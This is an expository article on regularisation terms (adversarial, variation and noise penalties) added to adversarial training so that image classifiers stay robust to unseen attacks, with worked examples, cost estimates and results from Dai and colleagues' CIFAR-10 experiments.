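# Regularisation during training for robustness to unseen attacks: noise, adversarial and variation terms

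## Attacks, adversarial training and the accuracy lost on unseen attacks

Robustness regularisation is a technique for training image classifiers that may be given tampered inputs. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "ship" or "frog". Small deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make it return the wrong label. The usual defence is to train the network on pictures that already contain such changes. This works against the kind of change in the training pictures but often fails against other kinds, and the person training the network can't control which kind an attacker will use. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective that grows when a small change to the input changes the network's outputs. The penalty is meant to keep the outputs steady even under kinds of change that were absent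 from training.

### Perturbations and their limits

Each attack has a perturbation set, the collection of altered versions of a picture that the attack may use. An adversarial example is any member of this set that the classifier mislabels. The set is limited so that the alterations do not change the picture's true label. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with one of a ship.

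The two commonest sets rest on a distance between pictures. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. If δ is the list of 3,072 changes, then

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|.$$

The ℓ2 distance adds up all the changes, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* includes a picture at an ℓ∞ distance of 32 (on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255) that a person can still classify.

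Common attack limits on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture moves each colour value by about 2.3/255. A change that moves every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit also allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, far more than the ℓ∞ limit permits. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids, so a network that resists every change within one limit can still fail on changes within the other.

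### Adversarial training, step by step

For each picture, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit (ten of them on CIFAR-10). A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the largest logit becomes the predicted label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class.

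Adversarial training keeps this loss and changes the pictures. It minimises the worst loss that the attack can cause:

$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\ \max_{x'\in C(x_i)} \ell\big(h(x'),y_i\big)$$

Here *h* maps a picture to its logits, *m* is the number of training pictures, *y*ᵢ is the true label of picture *x*ᵢ, and *C*(*x*ᵢ) is its perturbation set. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), generally following Madry and colleagues (2018). One round goes as follows, with the settings that *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

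1. Start at the original picture, or at a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the 3,072 colour values, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move a distance of 0.075 that way. (Despite the name, the search climbs.)
3. If the result lies more than 0.5 from the original, pull it back to the nearest point within the limit. This is the projection.
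4. Go back to step 2 until the search has taken ten steps.
5. Hold the perturbed picture fixed and adjust the network's weights so that the loss on it falls.

Ten steps of 0.075 could cover 0.75, so the search can reach the edge of the allowed region and then move along it. Each weight update needs about ten extra gradient computations. The search can also stop short of the true maximum, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

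Any gradient-based attack, not only an ℓ2 one, can generate the training images. The attack used for this is called the training attack. An unseen attack is one used only for testing.

### Twelve attacks and one model

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested their models on twelve attacks. Four are ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) and ReColor (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019). The other eight are the core attacks of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark from Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues' *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Each of the eight has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake in Snow, and a differentiable function that applies the effect to the picture. PGD searches over the settings instead of the pixels. The limit also applies to the settings, so comparing Snow's limit of 4 with Gabor's 0.03 doesn't show which attack distorts the picture more.

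The 2025 experiments used the attack strengths that Kaufmann and colleagues label "medium". The table gives their values for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet limits differ only for Gabor (0.04) and Snow (15). The last column shows the accuracy of one WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network common in this research. Dai and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks and no penalty.

| Attack | What it does to the picture | Limit | Accuracy |
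|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (training attack) | Changes colour values, within a cap on the overall change | 0.5 | 70.02% |
| ℓ∞ | Changes colour values, each by no more than the cap | 8/255 | 29.38% |
| StAdv | Shifts pixels' positions slightly | 0.05 | 0.79% |
| ReColor | Changes colours by a smooth function | 0.06 | 33.69% |
| Gabor | Covers the picture with Gabor noise, a striped texture | 0.03 | 66.93% |
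| Snow | Adds snowflakes and tunes the intensity of each | 4 | 24.59% |
| Pixel | Averages the colour within square blocks, more in some than in others | 5 | 14.99% |
| JPEG | Alters the picture in the compressed form that JPEG files use | 3/255 | 64.22% |
| Elastic | Warps the picture by a smoothed field of displacements | 0.25 | 45.13% |
| Wood | Overlays concentric waves that resemble wood grain | 0.05 | 70.85% |
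| Glitch | Greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels in each | 0.05 | 80.30% |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons and tunes their colour and borders | 0.1 | 30.08% |

The same model classifies 91.08% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy is 70.02% against ℓ2 attacks, which it was trained to resist, and close to zero against StAdv.

The model plausibly loses accuracy on StAdv partly because a small movement can change colour values a lot. If a sharp black-and-white edge runs down the whole picture and shifts sideways by a tenth of a pixel, one column of 32 pixels changes by 0.1 in each of its three colour values. That makes an ℓ2 distance of 0.98, nearly twice the limit in training, though a person would hardly notice the change. But the model keeps 45.13% accuracy on Elastic, which also warps pictures and which Kaufmann and colleagues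 adapted from StAdv. Elastic smooths the displacements and has its own limit, so we can't tell from the two figures how well the model copes with warping in general.

Wood and Glitch, both unseen, hurt this model less than the attack it trained on, and JPEG and Gabor hurt it only slightly more than those two. Most of the loss comes from StAdv, Pixel, Snow, ℓ∞, Kaleidoscope and ReColor. Another ℓ2-trained baseline in the same paper scores 2.08% on StAdv, so a difference of about a point between two single models means little.

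People can still recognise most pictures altered by such attacks. In a test by Kaufmann and colleagues, paid raters chose the right label for 91.2% of attacked ImageNet pictures, against 95.4% of clean ones. They did worst on Glitch, at 80.2%. These results are only a rough guide to CIFAR-10, whose photographs are far smaller, but unreadable pictures are unlikely to explain the model's failures on Snow or Pixel.

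### Clean, average and union accuracy

When a model has thirteen accuracies, the choice of how to summarise them matters a good deal. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures that the model labels correctly. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under each attack in a stated set. Union accuracy is stricter, because a picture counts only if the model labels it correctly under every attack in the set, as though an attacker could try them all and keep whichever worked.

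Ten test pictures and two attacks, A and B, are enough to show how these come apart. Suppose a trainer compares an old model with a new one:

| | Correct under A | Correct under B | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | pictures 1 to 6 | pictures 1 and 2 | 40% | 20% |
| New model | pictures 1 to 6 | pictures 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 | 55% | 20% |

The new model correctly classifies three more pictures under attack B, which raises its average accuracy over the two attacks by fifteen points. But attack A already breaks those three pictures (7, 8 and 9), so an attacker who can use both attacks succeeds as often as before. Only a gain on pictures 3 to 6 would have raised accuracy against the union of the two attacks.

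Union accuracy can never exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack, and it is often lower. The ℓ2-trained model averages 44.25% over the twelve attacks, or 41.90% over the eleven it was not trained on, but its union accuracy is 0.10%. Its accuracy under StAdv is 0.79%, so of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, it classifies 79 correctly under StAdv and only ten under all twelve attacks.

Average accuracy is appropriate when the model will face one unknown attack and each attack on the list is equally likely. Union accuracy is more appropriate if the adversary can choose a different attack for each image, and assuming such an adversary is usually safer for security. But union accuracy can hide progress, because if accuracy on one attack is near zero, union accuracy stays near zero even when accuracy on the other eleven improves.

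### How the problem got its name

Research on adversarial training long tested models on the same attack used to train them. In May 2019, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested adversarially trained models against 32 attacks of five types. They concluded that testing a wide range of perturbation sizes is necessary to determine whether robustness transfers. The earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), followed in August and gives an example of how testing only small distortions can mislead. An ℓ2-trained model seemed to defend well against small Elastic distortions but did not defend well against larger ones.

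More troublingly, they found that past a certain point, training against stronger ℓ∞ attacks made models more robust to ℓ∞ but less robust, on average, to six held-out attacks. They scored models so that 100 means matching the best result from training on the test attack itself. When they raised the ℓ∞ limit in training from 4 to 16 (out of 255), the score against ℓ∞ rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the mean held-out score fell from 42.3 to 37.5. At a limit of 32, the held-out score fell to 31.8. Kaufmann and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 with nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and picked the eight core attacks from these.

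In 2021 Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed perceptual adversarial training, which limits the training attack by an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal kept the training attack unchanged and added a penalty called variation regularisation. They also formally defined an unforeseen attack as one whose perturbation set strictly contains the training attack's. StAdv and a plain ℓ2 attack do not obviously have this relation, and the 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues drops the requirement. That paper compares four penalties, two of which need only random noise.

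### Where a penalty enters

All four penalties enter training in the same way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(h)=\mathcal{L}(h)+\lambda R(h)$$

The first term is the adversarial training loss from above. *R* measures how far the network's outputs move under some perturbation of the input, averaged over the training pictures, and the regularisation strength λ sets how much that movement counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training. Too large a λ can push the network towards returning the same logits for every picture, which makes *R* exactly zero but the network useless. Some intermediate value steadies the outputs and still lets the network tell the classes apart.

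A trainer can add the penalty at two stages, initial training and fine-tuning. Initial training starts from scratch and took 100 epochs (passes through the training data) in the 2025 experiments. Future attacks are unknown at this stage, and the penalty is meant to make the model less vulnerable to them. Fine-tuning happens after someone has found or published a new attack, and takes ten epochs at a much lower learning rate. The trainer can then generate the new attack and train on it directly, but doing so can reduce the model's robustness to the old one. Dai and colleagues treat this repeated updating as a separate problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the penalty is also meant to limit the loss of robustness to earlier attacks.

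## The four regularisation terms and how to compute them

Each of the four penalties is a distance between two lists of logits. They differ in which two pictures the trainer compares. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) compares the original picture with the allowed perturbation whose logits lie furthest from the original's. Variation regularisation (VR) compares the two allowed perturbations whose logits lie furthest from each other. Uniform regularisation (UR) and Gaussian regularisation (GR) compare the original with a copy to which the trainer has added random noise. Write *r*(*x*) for the penalty on a single picture *x*, with *a* and *b* for allowed perturbations of it, *u* for uniform noise and *g* for Gaussian noise:

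$$r_{\text{ALR}}(x)=\max_{a\in C(x)}\|h(a)-h(x)\|_2$$

$$r_{\text{VR}}(x)=\max_{a,b\in C(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2$$

$$r_{\text{UR}}(x)=\|h(x+u)-h(x)\|_2, \qquad r_{\text{GR}}(x)=\|h(x+g)-h(x)\|_2$$

The term *R* in the training loss is the average of *r* over the training images. On CIFAR-10, *u* and *g* are each lists of 3,072 independent random numbers, drawn again for each image. The numbers in *u* are uniform between −σ and σ, and those in *g* are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In the 2025 experiments, σ was 2 for UR and 0.2 for GR.

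None of the formulas contains the true label, so a model that gives the same wrong logits for every version of a picture has a penalty of zero. Only the adversarial training loss pushes it towards the right answer.

The noise formulas above differ slightly from those printed by Dai and colleagues, who write the noisy input as *x*′ ∼ *N*(0, σ²), which leaves out the picture. Taken literally, their formula would pull the logits of every picture towards the logits of random noise, and so towards one another. They describe the inputs as randomly sampled perturbations, so they almost certainly add the noise to the picture.

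### One training step

The pseudocode uses the 2025 settings, with ten search steps for the main attack, one search step for ALR or VR, and one random draw for UR or GR. `ascend` is one PGD step that increases the stated quantity, and `project` is the projection after that step.

```
TRAINING STEP  (pictures x, labels y)
    x_adv = x
    repeat 10 times:
        x_adv = project(ascend(x_adv, cross_entropy(h(x_adv), y)))
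    R = ALR(x), VR(x), UR(x) or GR(x)
    loss = cross_entropy(h(x_adv), y) + λ · R
    adjust the weights of h so that loss falls

ALR(x)
    a = random allowed perturbation of x
    a = project(ascend(a, ‖h(a) − h(x)‖₂))
    return ‖h(a) − h(x)‖₂

VR(x)
    a, b = two random allowed perturbations of x
    move a and b one step each, to raise ‖h(a) − h(b)‖₂
    project both
    return ‖h(a) − h(b)‖₂

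UR(x)
    u = uniform noise between −2 and 2
    return ‖h(x + u) − h(x)‖₂

GR(x)
    g = Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2
    return ‖h(x + g) − h(x)‖₂
```

The search for ALR starts at a small random displacement from the original picture, because the distance at the picture itself is zero and its gradient gives no direction in which to climb. The main attack doesn't have this problem and can start at the original picture.

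When Dai and colleagues introduced VR in 2022, they used ten steps for both the main attack and the search for the penalty. They also tried a single step for both. With ℓ2 attacks and a small network (ResNet-18), this kept most of the benefit. Union accuracy was 10.09% with one step, 11.77% with ten steps and 0.33% with no penalty. With ℓ∞ attacks, a single step worked badly. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the main attack, because adversarial training with a single ℓ∞ step is a poor defence on its own. The 2025 recipe should avoid this problem because it shortens only the search for the penalty.

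### Penalties for StAdv and ReColor

For StAdv and ReColor, the trainer computes ALR by keeping the attack's own search and changing its objective. It can't search for the furthest logits by changing pixel values freely, because neither attack works by adding a list of changes to the colour values. StAdv gives each pixel a displacement and adjusts all the displacements, together called a flow field, to make the classifier err. To compute ALR, the trainer runs the same search but replaces the classification part of the objective with the distance ‖*h*(*a*) − *h*(*x*)‖₂.

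VR needs two flow fields, *f*₁ and *f*₂. Dai and colleagues find them together by maximising

$$\|h(f_1(x))-h(f_2(x))\|_2-\tau\big(\ell_{\text{flow}}(f_1)+\ell_{\text{flow}}(f_2)\big).$$

The ℓ_flow terms grow with the spatial distortion, and τ sets their weight. Without them, the search could severely distort the image. ReColor replaces the flow field with a colour-changing function and adds a clipping step to keep each colour within its limit. The same substitution works in perceptual adversarial training.

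UR and GR need none of this because they use the same noise whatever the training attack, so they are easy to add to existing code. But if the trainer switches from ℓ2 to StAdv, UR and GR still measure how the logits respond to noise, while ALR starts to measure how they respond to shifted pixels.

### VR lies between ALR and twice ALR

ALR and VR bound each other. For a picture *x*, VR is a maximum over all pairs (*a*, *b*) of allowed perturbations, and ALR is the same maximum with *b* fixed at *x*. If the unchanged picture counts as an allowed perturbation, as is usual, the pairs (*a*, *x*) are among those in VR's maximum, so ALR ≤ VR.

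For the upper limit, go from one perturbation to the other by way of the original:

$$\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2\le\|h(a)-h(x)\|_2+\|h(x)-h(b)\|_2.$$

Neither distance on the right can exceed the largest distance from the original, which is ALR for this picture. So VR ≤ 2 ALR, and averaging over the training pictures preserves both inequalities:

$$R_{\text{ALR}}\le R_{\text{VR}}\le 2R_{\text{ALR}}.$$

Both limits can occur. Suppose a model has one logit, which equals 8 on the original picture. If perturbations can move it anywhere between 5 and 8, ALR and VR are both 3. If they can move it anywhere between 5 and 11, ALR is still 3 but VR is 6.

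This matters when comparing strengths. In their main comparison of the four terms, Dai and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for VR and λ = 0.5 for ALR. For any given network, 0.2 × VR is at most 0.4 × ALR, so VR had the weaker penalty throughout. (The inequalities hold for the true maxima. Estimates from a single search step need not obey them.)

### A classifier with one linear logit

A very small model shows how the adversarial and random penalties compare. It is a classifier with a single logit *h*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, where *w* is a list of 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. Adding δ to the picture changes the logit by *w*·δ.

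The strongest ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 points δ along *w* and moves the logit by 0.5‖*w*‖. Gaussian noise *g* with σ = 0.2 points in a random direction and moves the logit by *w*·*g*, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2‖*w*‖. The average size of this movement is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, which gives 0.16‖*w*‖. The noise moves the logit less than the attack does, even though it is far longer, at about 0.2 × √3072 ≈ 11, because the contributions of its components largely cancel. An attack as long as the noise would move the logit about seventy times as far as the noise does on average.

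Uniform noise between −2 and 2 has a standard deviation of 1.15 per colour value and a total length of about 64. If the weights are spread over many colour values, the noise moves the logit by 0.92‖*w*‖ on average.

| Penalty | Length of perturbation | Movement of the logit | λ in the 2025 comparison | λ × movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50‖*w*‖ | 0.5 | 0.25‖*w*‖ |
| VR, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 0.5 each | 1.00‖*w*‖ | 0.2 | 0.20‖*w*‖ |
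| GR, σ = 0.2 | about 11 | 0.16‖*w*‖ | 0.5 | 0.08‖*w*‖ |
| UR, σ = 2 | about 64 | 0.92‖*w*‖ | 5 | 4.6‖*w*‖ |

Every entry in the last column is a multiple of ‖*w*‖, so for this classifier the four penalties differ only in strength. UR is 18 times as strong as ALR. A value of λ therefore means little unless one knows which penalty it multiplies and, for noise, the value of σ. Dai and colleagues also found that raising σ in real networks had much the same effect as raising λ.

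The figures for ALR and VR assume a perfect search. Suppose the ALR search starts in a random direction on the edge of the allowed region and takes a single step of 0.075, the same step size as in the main attack. The search then moves the logit by only about 0.08‖*w*‖, a sixth of the maximum. Ten steps move it by about 0.45‖*w*‖. With a linear logit, the shortfall has the same effect as a smaller λ. In a deep network, a single step can also miss the worst direction altogether.

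With several logits, the average sensitivity over all directions doesn't determine the sensitivity in the worst direction. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each have ten logits and the same sum of squared weights, *s*². Classifier A's logits all respond to the same single direction in the picture, while classifier B's sensitivity is spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions.

| | ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 |
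|---|---|---|
| Classifier A (one direction) | 0.50*s* | 0.16*s* |
| Classifier B (ten directions) | 0.16*s* | 0.20*s* |

The attack moves A's logits three times as far as B's, so ALR is larger for A, but GR is slightly smaller. Lowering a noise penalty reduces the network's total sensitivity without specifically targeting a single steep direction, which is what an attacker looks for. The main attack in adversarial training does target such directions, so UR and GR make more sense as additions to adversarial training than as replacements for it.

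### How large is the noise in UR?

A σ of 2 is very large for colour values between 0 and 1. The noisy picture has values anywhere from −2 to 3, unlike any real picture. The 2025 paper mentions neither clipping nor rescaling in its formulas or training set-up, and either would change the penalty.

If the code clips the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1, three quarters of them become exactly 0 or 1, whatever the original picture was. The average clipped value is 0.375 plus a quarter of the original value, so only a faint trace of the picture remains, and UR would compare each picture with something close to random noise.

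Alternatively, the code may add the noise after normalisation, the common step of subtracting the mean colour and dividing by the standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 that standard deviation is about 0.25, so noise of ±2 in normalised units would be about ±0.5 in colour values, and the linear logit would move by 0.23‖*w*‖ instead of 0.92‖*w*‖.

Readers reproducing UR should check the line that creates the noise in the authors' public code (inspire-group/continual_robust_training) before copying σ = 2 and λ = 5, because λ = 5 could otherwise be four times too strong or too weak.

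### TRADES and logit pairing

ALR closely resembles TRADES, a widely used defence that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Both search for the perturbation that changes the outputs most, but TRADES measures the change as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probabilities, while ALR uses the Euclidean distance between logits. TRADES also applies its cross-entropy loss to the original pictures, so all its robustness comes from the penalty, whereas here ALR is added to a loss that already uses attacked pictures.

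The two distances can rank the same changes very differently. Take a model with two classes, and hold the second logit at 0:

| First logit, before and after | Does the label change? | Euclidean distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 6 | No | 4 | 0.002 |
| 1 → −1 | Yes | 2 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the model's confidence falls from 99.995% to 99.75%. The KL divergence for this change is almost zero, but the Euclidean distance is twice that of the change that flips the label. ALR therefore keeps acting on pictures that the model already classifies with high confidence. This may help against unseen attacks, since a logit that falls steeply within the training limit without changing the label could fall much further outside it. But ALR also penalises changes that would never have mattered. A network can also halve ALR by halving all its logits, without changing any predicted label,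 although this raises the cross-entropy on pictures that the model classifies correctly.

Adversarial logit pairing (Kannan and colleagues, 2018) is even closer to ALR in form, because it also penalises an ℓ2 distance between logits. It compares the original's logits with those of the adversarial example that the main attack found by raising the classification loss. ALR instead runs a separate search for the largest logit distance, without using the label. This difference is modest. The robustness first reported for logit pairing did not hold against stronger attacks.

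### Where the noise penalties come from

Training with noise is much older than adversarial training. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), Christopher Bishop showed that adding noise to the inputs acts like adding a penalty to the loss. For a linear model with squared error it takes one line. If *g* is noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+g)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2,$$

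because the cross term averages to zero. The first part is the ordinary error on the clean input. The second is a Tikhonov penalty, which grows with the squared size of the weights. For a neural network the result holds approximately when the noise is small, with the squared derivatives of the outputs in place of ‖*w*‖². Noise of length 11 or 64 is not small in this sense, so Bishop's result explains the origin of GR and UR better than it explains their behaviour at the 2025 settings.

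Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) made the penalty explicit in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*. They computed the main loss on the clean picture and added a separate term for the difference between the outputs for that picture and for a copy with Gaussian noise. GR has the same structure, but the 2025 work combines the noise term with adversarial training and tests the result on unseen attacks.

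Jin and Rinard (2020) had already used a random penalty for this purpose, without adversarial training. Their perturbation *p* moved every colour value up or down at random by a fixed amount ε. They penalised the squared distance between the outputs for *x* + *p* and *x* − *p*, and also differences in which of the network's units were active. Dai and colleagues give Jin and Rinard's ε as 2 to 8 and call their own limits smaller. One of those limits was 8/255, so the range for ε probably isn't in steps of 1/255. That would make UR's σ of 2 less unusual than it looks.

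### What the penalties cost

Adversarial training spends most of its time running images forwards and backwards through the network, so counting these passes gives a fair estimate of how much time a penalty should add. Without a penalty, a training step needs ten passes for the main attack and one for the weight update. UR and GR each add two, for the original and the noisy copy. ALR adds the same two, plus one for each search step. VR adds two for its final pair of images, plus two for each search step.

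| Training | Passes per step | Cost relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11 | 1.0 |
| UR or GR | 13 | 1.2 |
| ALR, one search step | 14 | 1.3 |
| VR, one search step | 15 | 1.4 |
| ALR, ten search steps | 23 | 2.1 |
| VR, ten search steps | 33 | 3.0 |

The last row agrees with the 2022 paper, in which Dai and colleagues warn that VR can make training three times as expensive.

Measured times for ALR are less clear, because Dai and colleagues report two sets of times for the same ℓ2 training run on CIFAR-10. One table lists 8.68 hours without ALR and 17.17 hours with it, an increase of 98%. Another lists 8.35 and 11.15 hours, an increase of 34%. Both tables give identical accuracies for the ALR model, so they describe one model rather than two runs stopped at different points. The lower figure is more believable because it is 1.34 times the baseline, close to the estimate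 of 1.3, and because a version of ALR that acts on an earlier layer took 11.13 hours. However, their headline total of 26.86 hours for training against four attacks in sequence includes the higher figure.

The other runs show increases of 48% for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, and 26% for ℓ2 and 57% for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These percentages are rough because, for training from scratch, the time is scaled to the epoch at which the model did best. If one model peaks at epoch 76 and another at epoch 100, the second appears to take 32% longer even when every epoch takes the same time.

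The main comparison of the four terms lists accuracies but no times, so the saving from UR and GR can only be estimated by counting passes. Noise needs 13 passes and one-step ALR needs 14, a saving of only about 7%, because the ten-step main attack accounts for most of the passes in both. The paper presents noise as the more efficient option, which it would be against ten-step ALR or VR. But the experiments used the one-step versions, and compared with those, the saving in computation is a weak reason to prefer noise.

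### Logits or features

A trainer can also apply the penalty to the features, the inputs that the network's last layer combines linearly into logits. A WideResNet-28-10 has 640 features and, on CIFAR-10, ten logits, so the features can change along at least 630 independent directions without affecting the logits. A feature penalty restricts these changes too, even though they can't change the label. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging the last layer's weights, which leaves the logits as sensitive as before.

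In the 2025 experiments the feature penalty did worse in initial training. These are the results for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, with union accuracy over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor:

| | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 1.24% |
| ALR on logits, λ = 1 | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 31.27% |
| ALR on features, λ = 5 | 83.70% | 63.10% | 26.57% | 20.16% |

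The feature penalty lowers clean accuracy by six more points and improves accuracy against StAdv by less. However, each row is a single model and the two values of λ are not comparable, so a weaker feature penalty might have kept more of the clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues found that the two versions were comparably robust after fine-tuning, but the feature version still lost more clean accuracy.

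The 2022 results for VR show a much smaller difference between logits and features. With a ResNet-18 and ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues measured a union accuracy of 11.77% with VR on the logits and 10.83% with VR on the features, at almost the same clean accuracy (85.21% and 84.75%). On CIFAR-100, the union accuracies were 3.11% and 3.14%. On ImageNette with ℓ2 training, the features gave a higher union accuracy than the logits (7.75% against 6.80%), but clean accuracy was two points lower. Logits are the safer default because they take no more computation, and using features loses some clean accuracy without consistently improving robustness.

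## Why stable logits could help against an unseen attack

An attack can raise the classification loss only by moving the logits, so if no allowed perturbation moves a picture's logits far, none can raise the loss on that picture by much. ALR and VR limit this movement under the training attack. They help against an unseen attack only if the logits also move less under perturbations that were absent from training. Dai and colleagues offered one mathematical argument for this in 2022 and another in 2025, but for deep networks neither establishes the link between logit movement under the training attack and under unseen attacks.

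### The 2022 bound

Write *S*(*x*) for the perturbations of picture *x* that the training attack may use, and *T*(*x*) for those that the unseen attack may use. Dai and colleagues define the variation of a network *h* over a perturbation set *N* as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\max_{a,b\in N(x)}\|h(a)-h(b)\|_2,$$

where the average runs over all the pictures that the network might meet. VR is the same quantity for *N* = *S*, averaged over the training pictures.

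The argument needs a loss that is Lipschitz in the logits, meaning that moving the logits by a distance *d* changes the loss by at most *Kd* for some constant *K*. For cross-entropy, *K* is √2. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. If the true class has probability *p*, that entry has size 1 − *p* and the others add up to 1 − *p*, so the gradient's length is at most √2(1 − *p*), and so never more than √2.

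Let *L*<sub>S</sub> and *L*<sub>T</sub> be the average losses under the worst perturbations in *S* and *T*. If *T* contains all of *S*, then

$$L_T-L_S\le K\,V(h,T).$$

To prove it, take one picture and let *a* and *b* be the perturbations with the highest loss in *T* and *S* respectively. Their losses differ by at most *K* times the distance between *h*(*a*) and *h*(*b*). Both perturbations lie in *T*, so this distance is at most the largest such distance for any two perturbations in *T*. Averaging over pictures gives the result.

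### From one attack's variation to the other's

The trainer can't compute *V*(*h*, *T*) without knowing the unseen attack. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function *s*, an idea they took from work on generalising across data sources. It must satisfy

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every network *h* in the class under consideration. It must also increase with its argument, never fall below it, and shrink to zero as the argument does. If such a function exists, then *L*<sub>T</sub> − *L*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *K* *s*(*V*(*h*, *S*)), and a trainer can tighten the bound by lowering the variation under the training attack, even without knowing what *s* is.

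Sometimes no expansion function exists. Suppose *S*(*x*) contains only the unchanged picture, which amounts to training without an attack. Every network then has zero variation over *S*, even if it varies over *T*. Since *s*(0) = 0, *s* can't bound a positive variation over *T*.

The same thing can happen with a real training attack. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Let *w* be a weight vector with ℓ2 norm 1, and suppose *w*·*x* is at most 1 for every real picture. A unit that computes max(0, *w*·*x* − 1.5) then outputs zero under every ℓ2 perturbation of size up to 0.5. If perturbations can have size up to 1, *w*·*x* can approach 2, and the unit's output can be positive. If a network's logits depend only on this unit, they don't vary under the training attack but can vary under the larger one. So no expansion function covers all ReLU networks,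 and the argument has to assume that training doesn't produce networks like this.

Linear networks can't behave in this way. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between ℓp attacks when the logits are a linear function of the picture, *h*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*. The CIFAR-10 limits give a concrete case. Let *q* be the largest factor by which *W* stretches any vector. Two perturbations within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 can lie 1 apart, so the variation over *S* is *q*. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so two such perturbations lie at most 3.48 apart and the variation is at most 3.48*q*. The function *s*(*z*) = 3.48*z* is therefore enough. (The theorem also assumes a bounded ratio between the largest and smallest stretch, but this calculation doesn't need it.)

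Dai and colleagues tested linear networks with random weights, using an ℓ2 limit of 0.01 in training and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 for the unseen attack. The reasoning above implies that the slope of *s* is at most 25 for inputs of 25 numbers and 50 for inputs of 100. They measured slopes of about 21 and 39.

### Slopes fitted to 315 networks

Dai and colleagues measured the relation in deep networks. For each training attack, they took 21 saved versions from each of 15 ResNet-18 training runs, some with VR and some without, giving 315 networks. They plotted each network's variation under the unseen attack against its variation under the training attack, then drew the shallowest line through the origin that lay above all the points.

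Any finite set of networks has such a line, provided that each network has some variation under the training attack, so the line's existence is no evidence for the theory. Its slope and the accuracy of the predictions that follow from it are more informative. Dai and colleagues used the lines to predict the cross-entropy loss under unseen attacks, and the slopes below follow from their predictions with *K* = √2.

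| Training attack | Unseen attack | Slope | Loss without VR, predicted / measured | Loss with VR, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.7 | 12.85 / 2.44 | 3.64 / 1.76 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 1.3 | 9.87 / 5.13 | 3.05 / 2.11 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16 | 18.52 / 2.65 | 5.38 / 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 14 | 16.51 / 12.26 | 4.88 / 2.10 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.1 | 1.91 / 1.93 | 1.16 / 1.51 |

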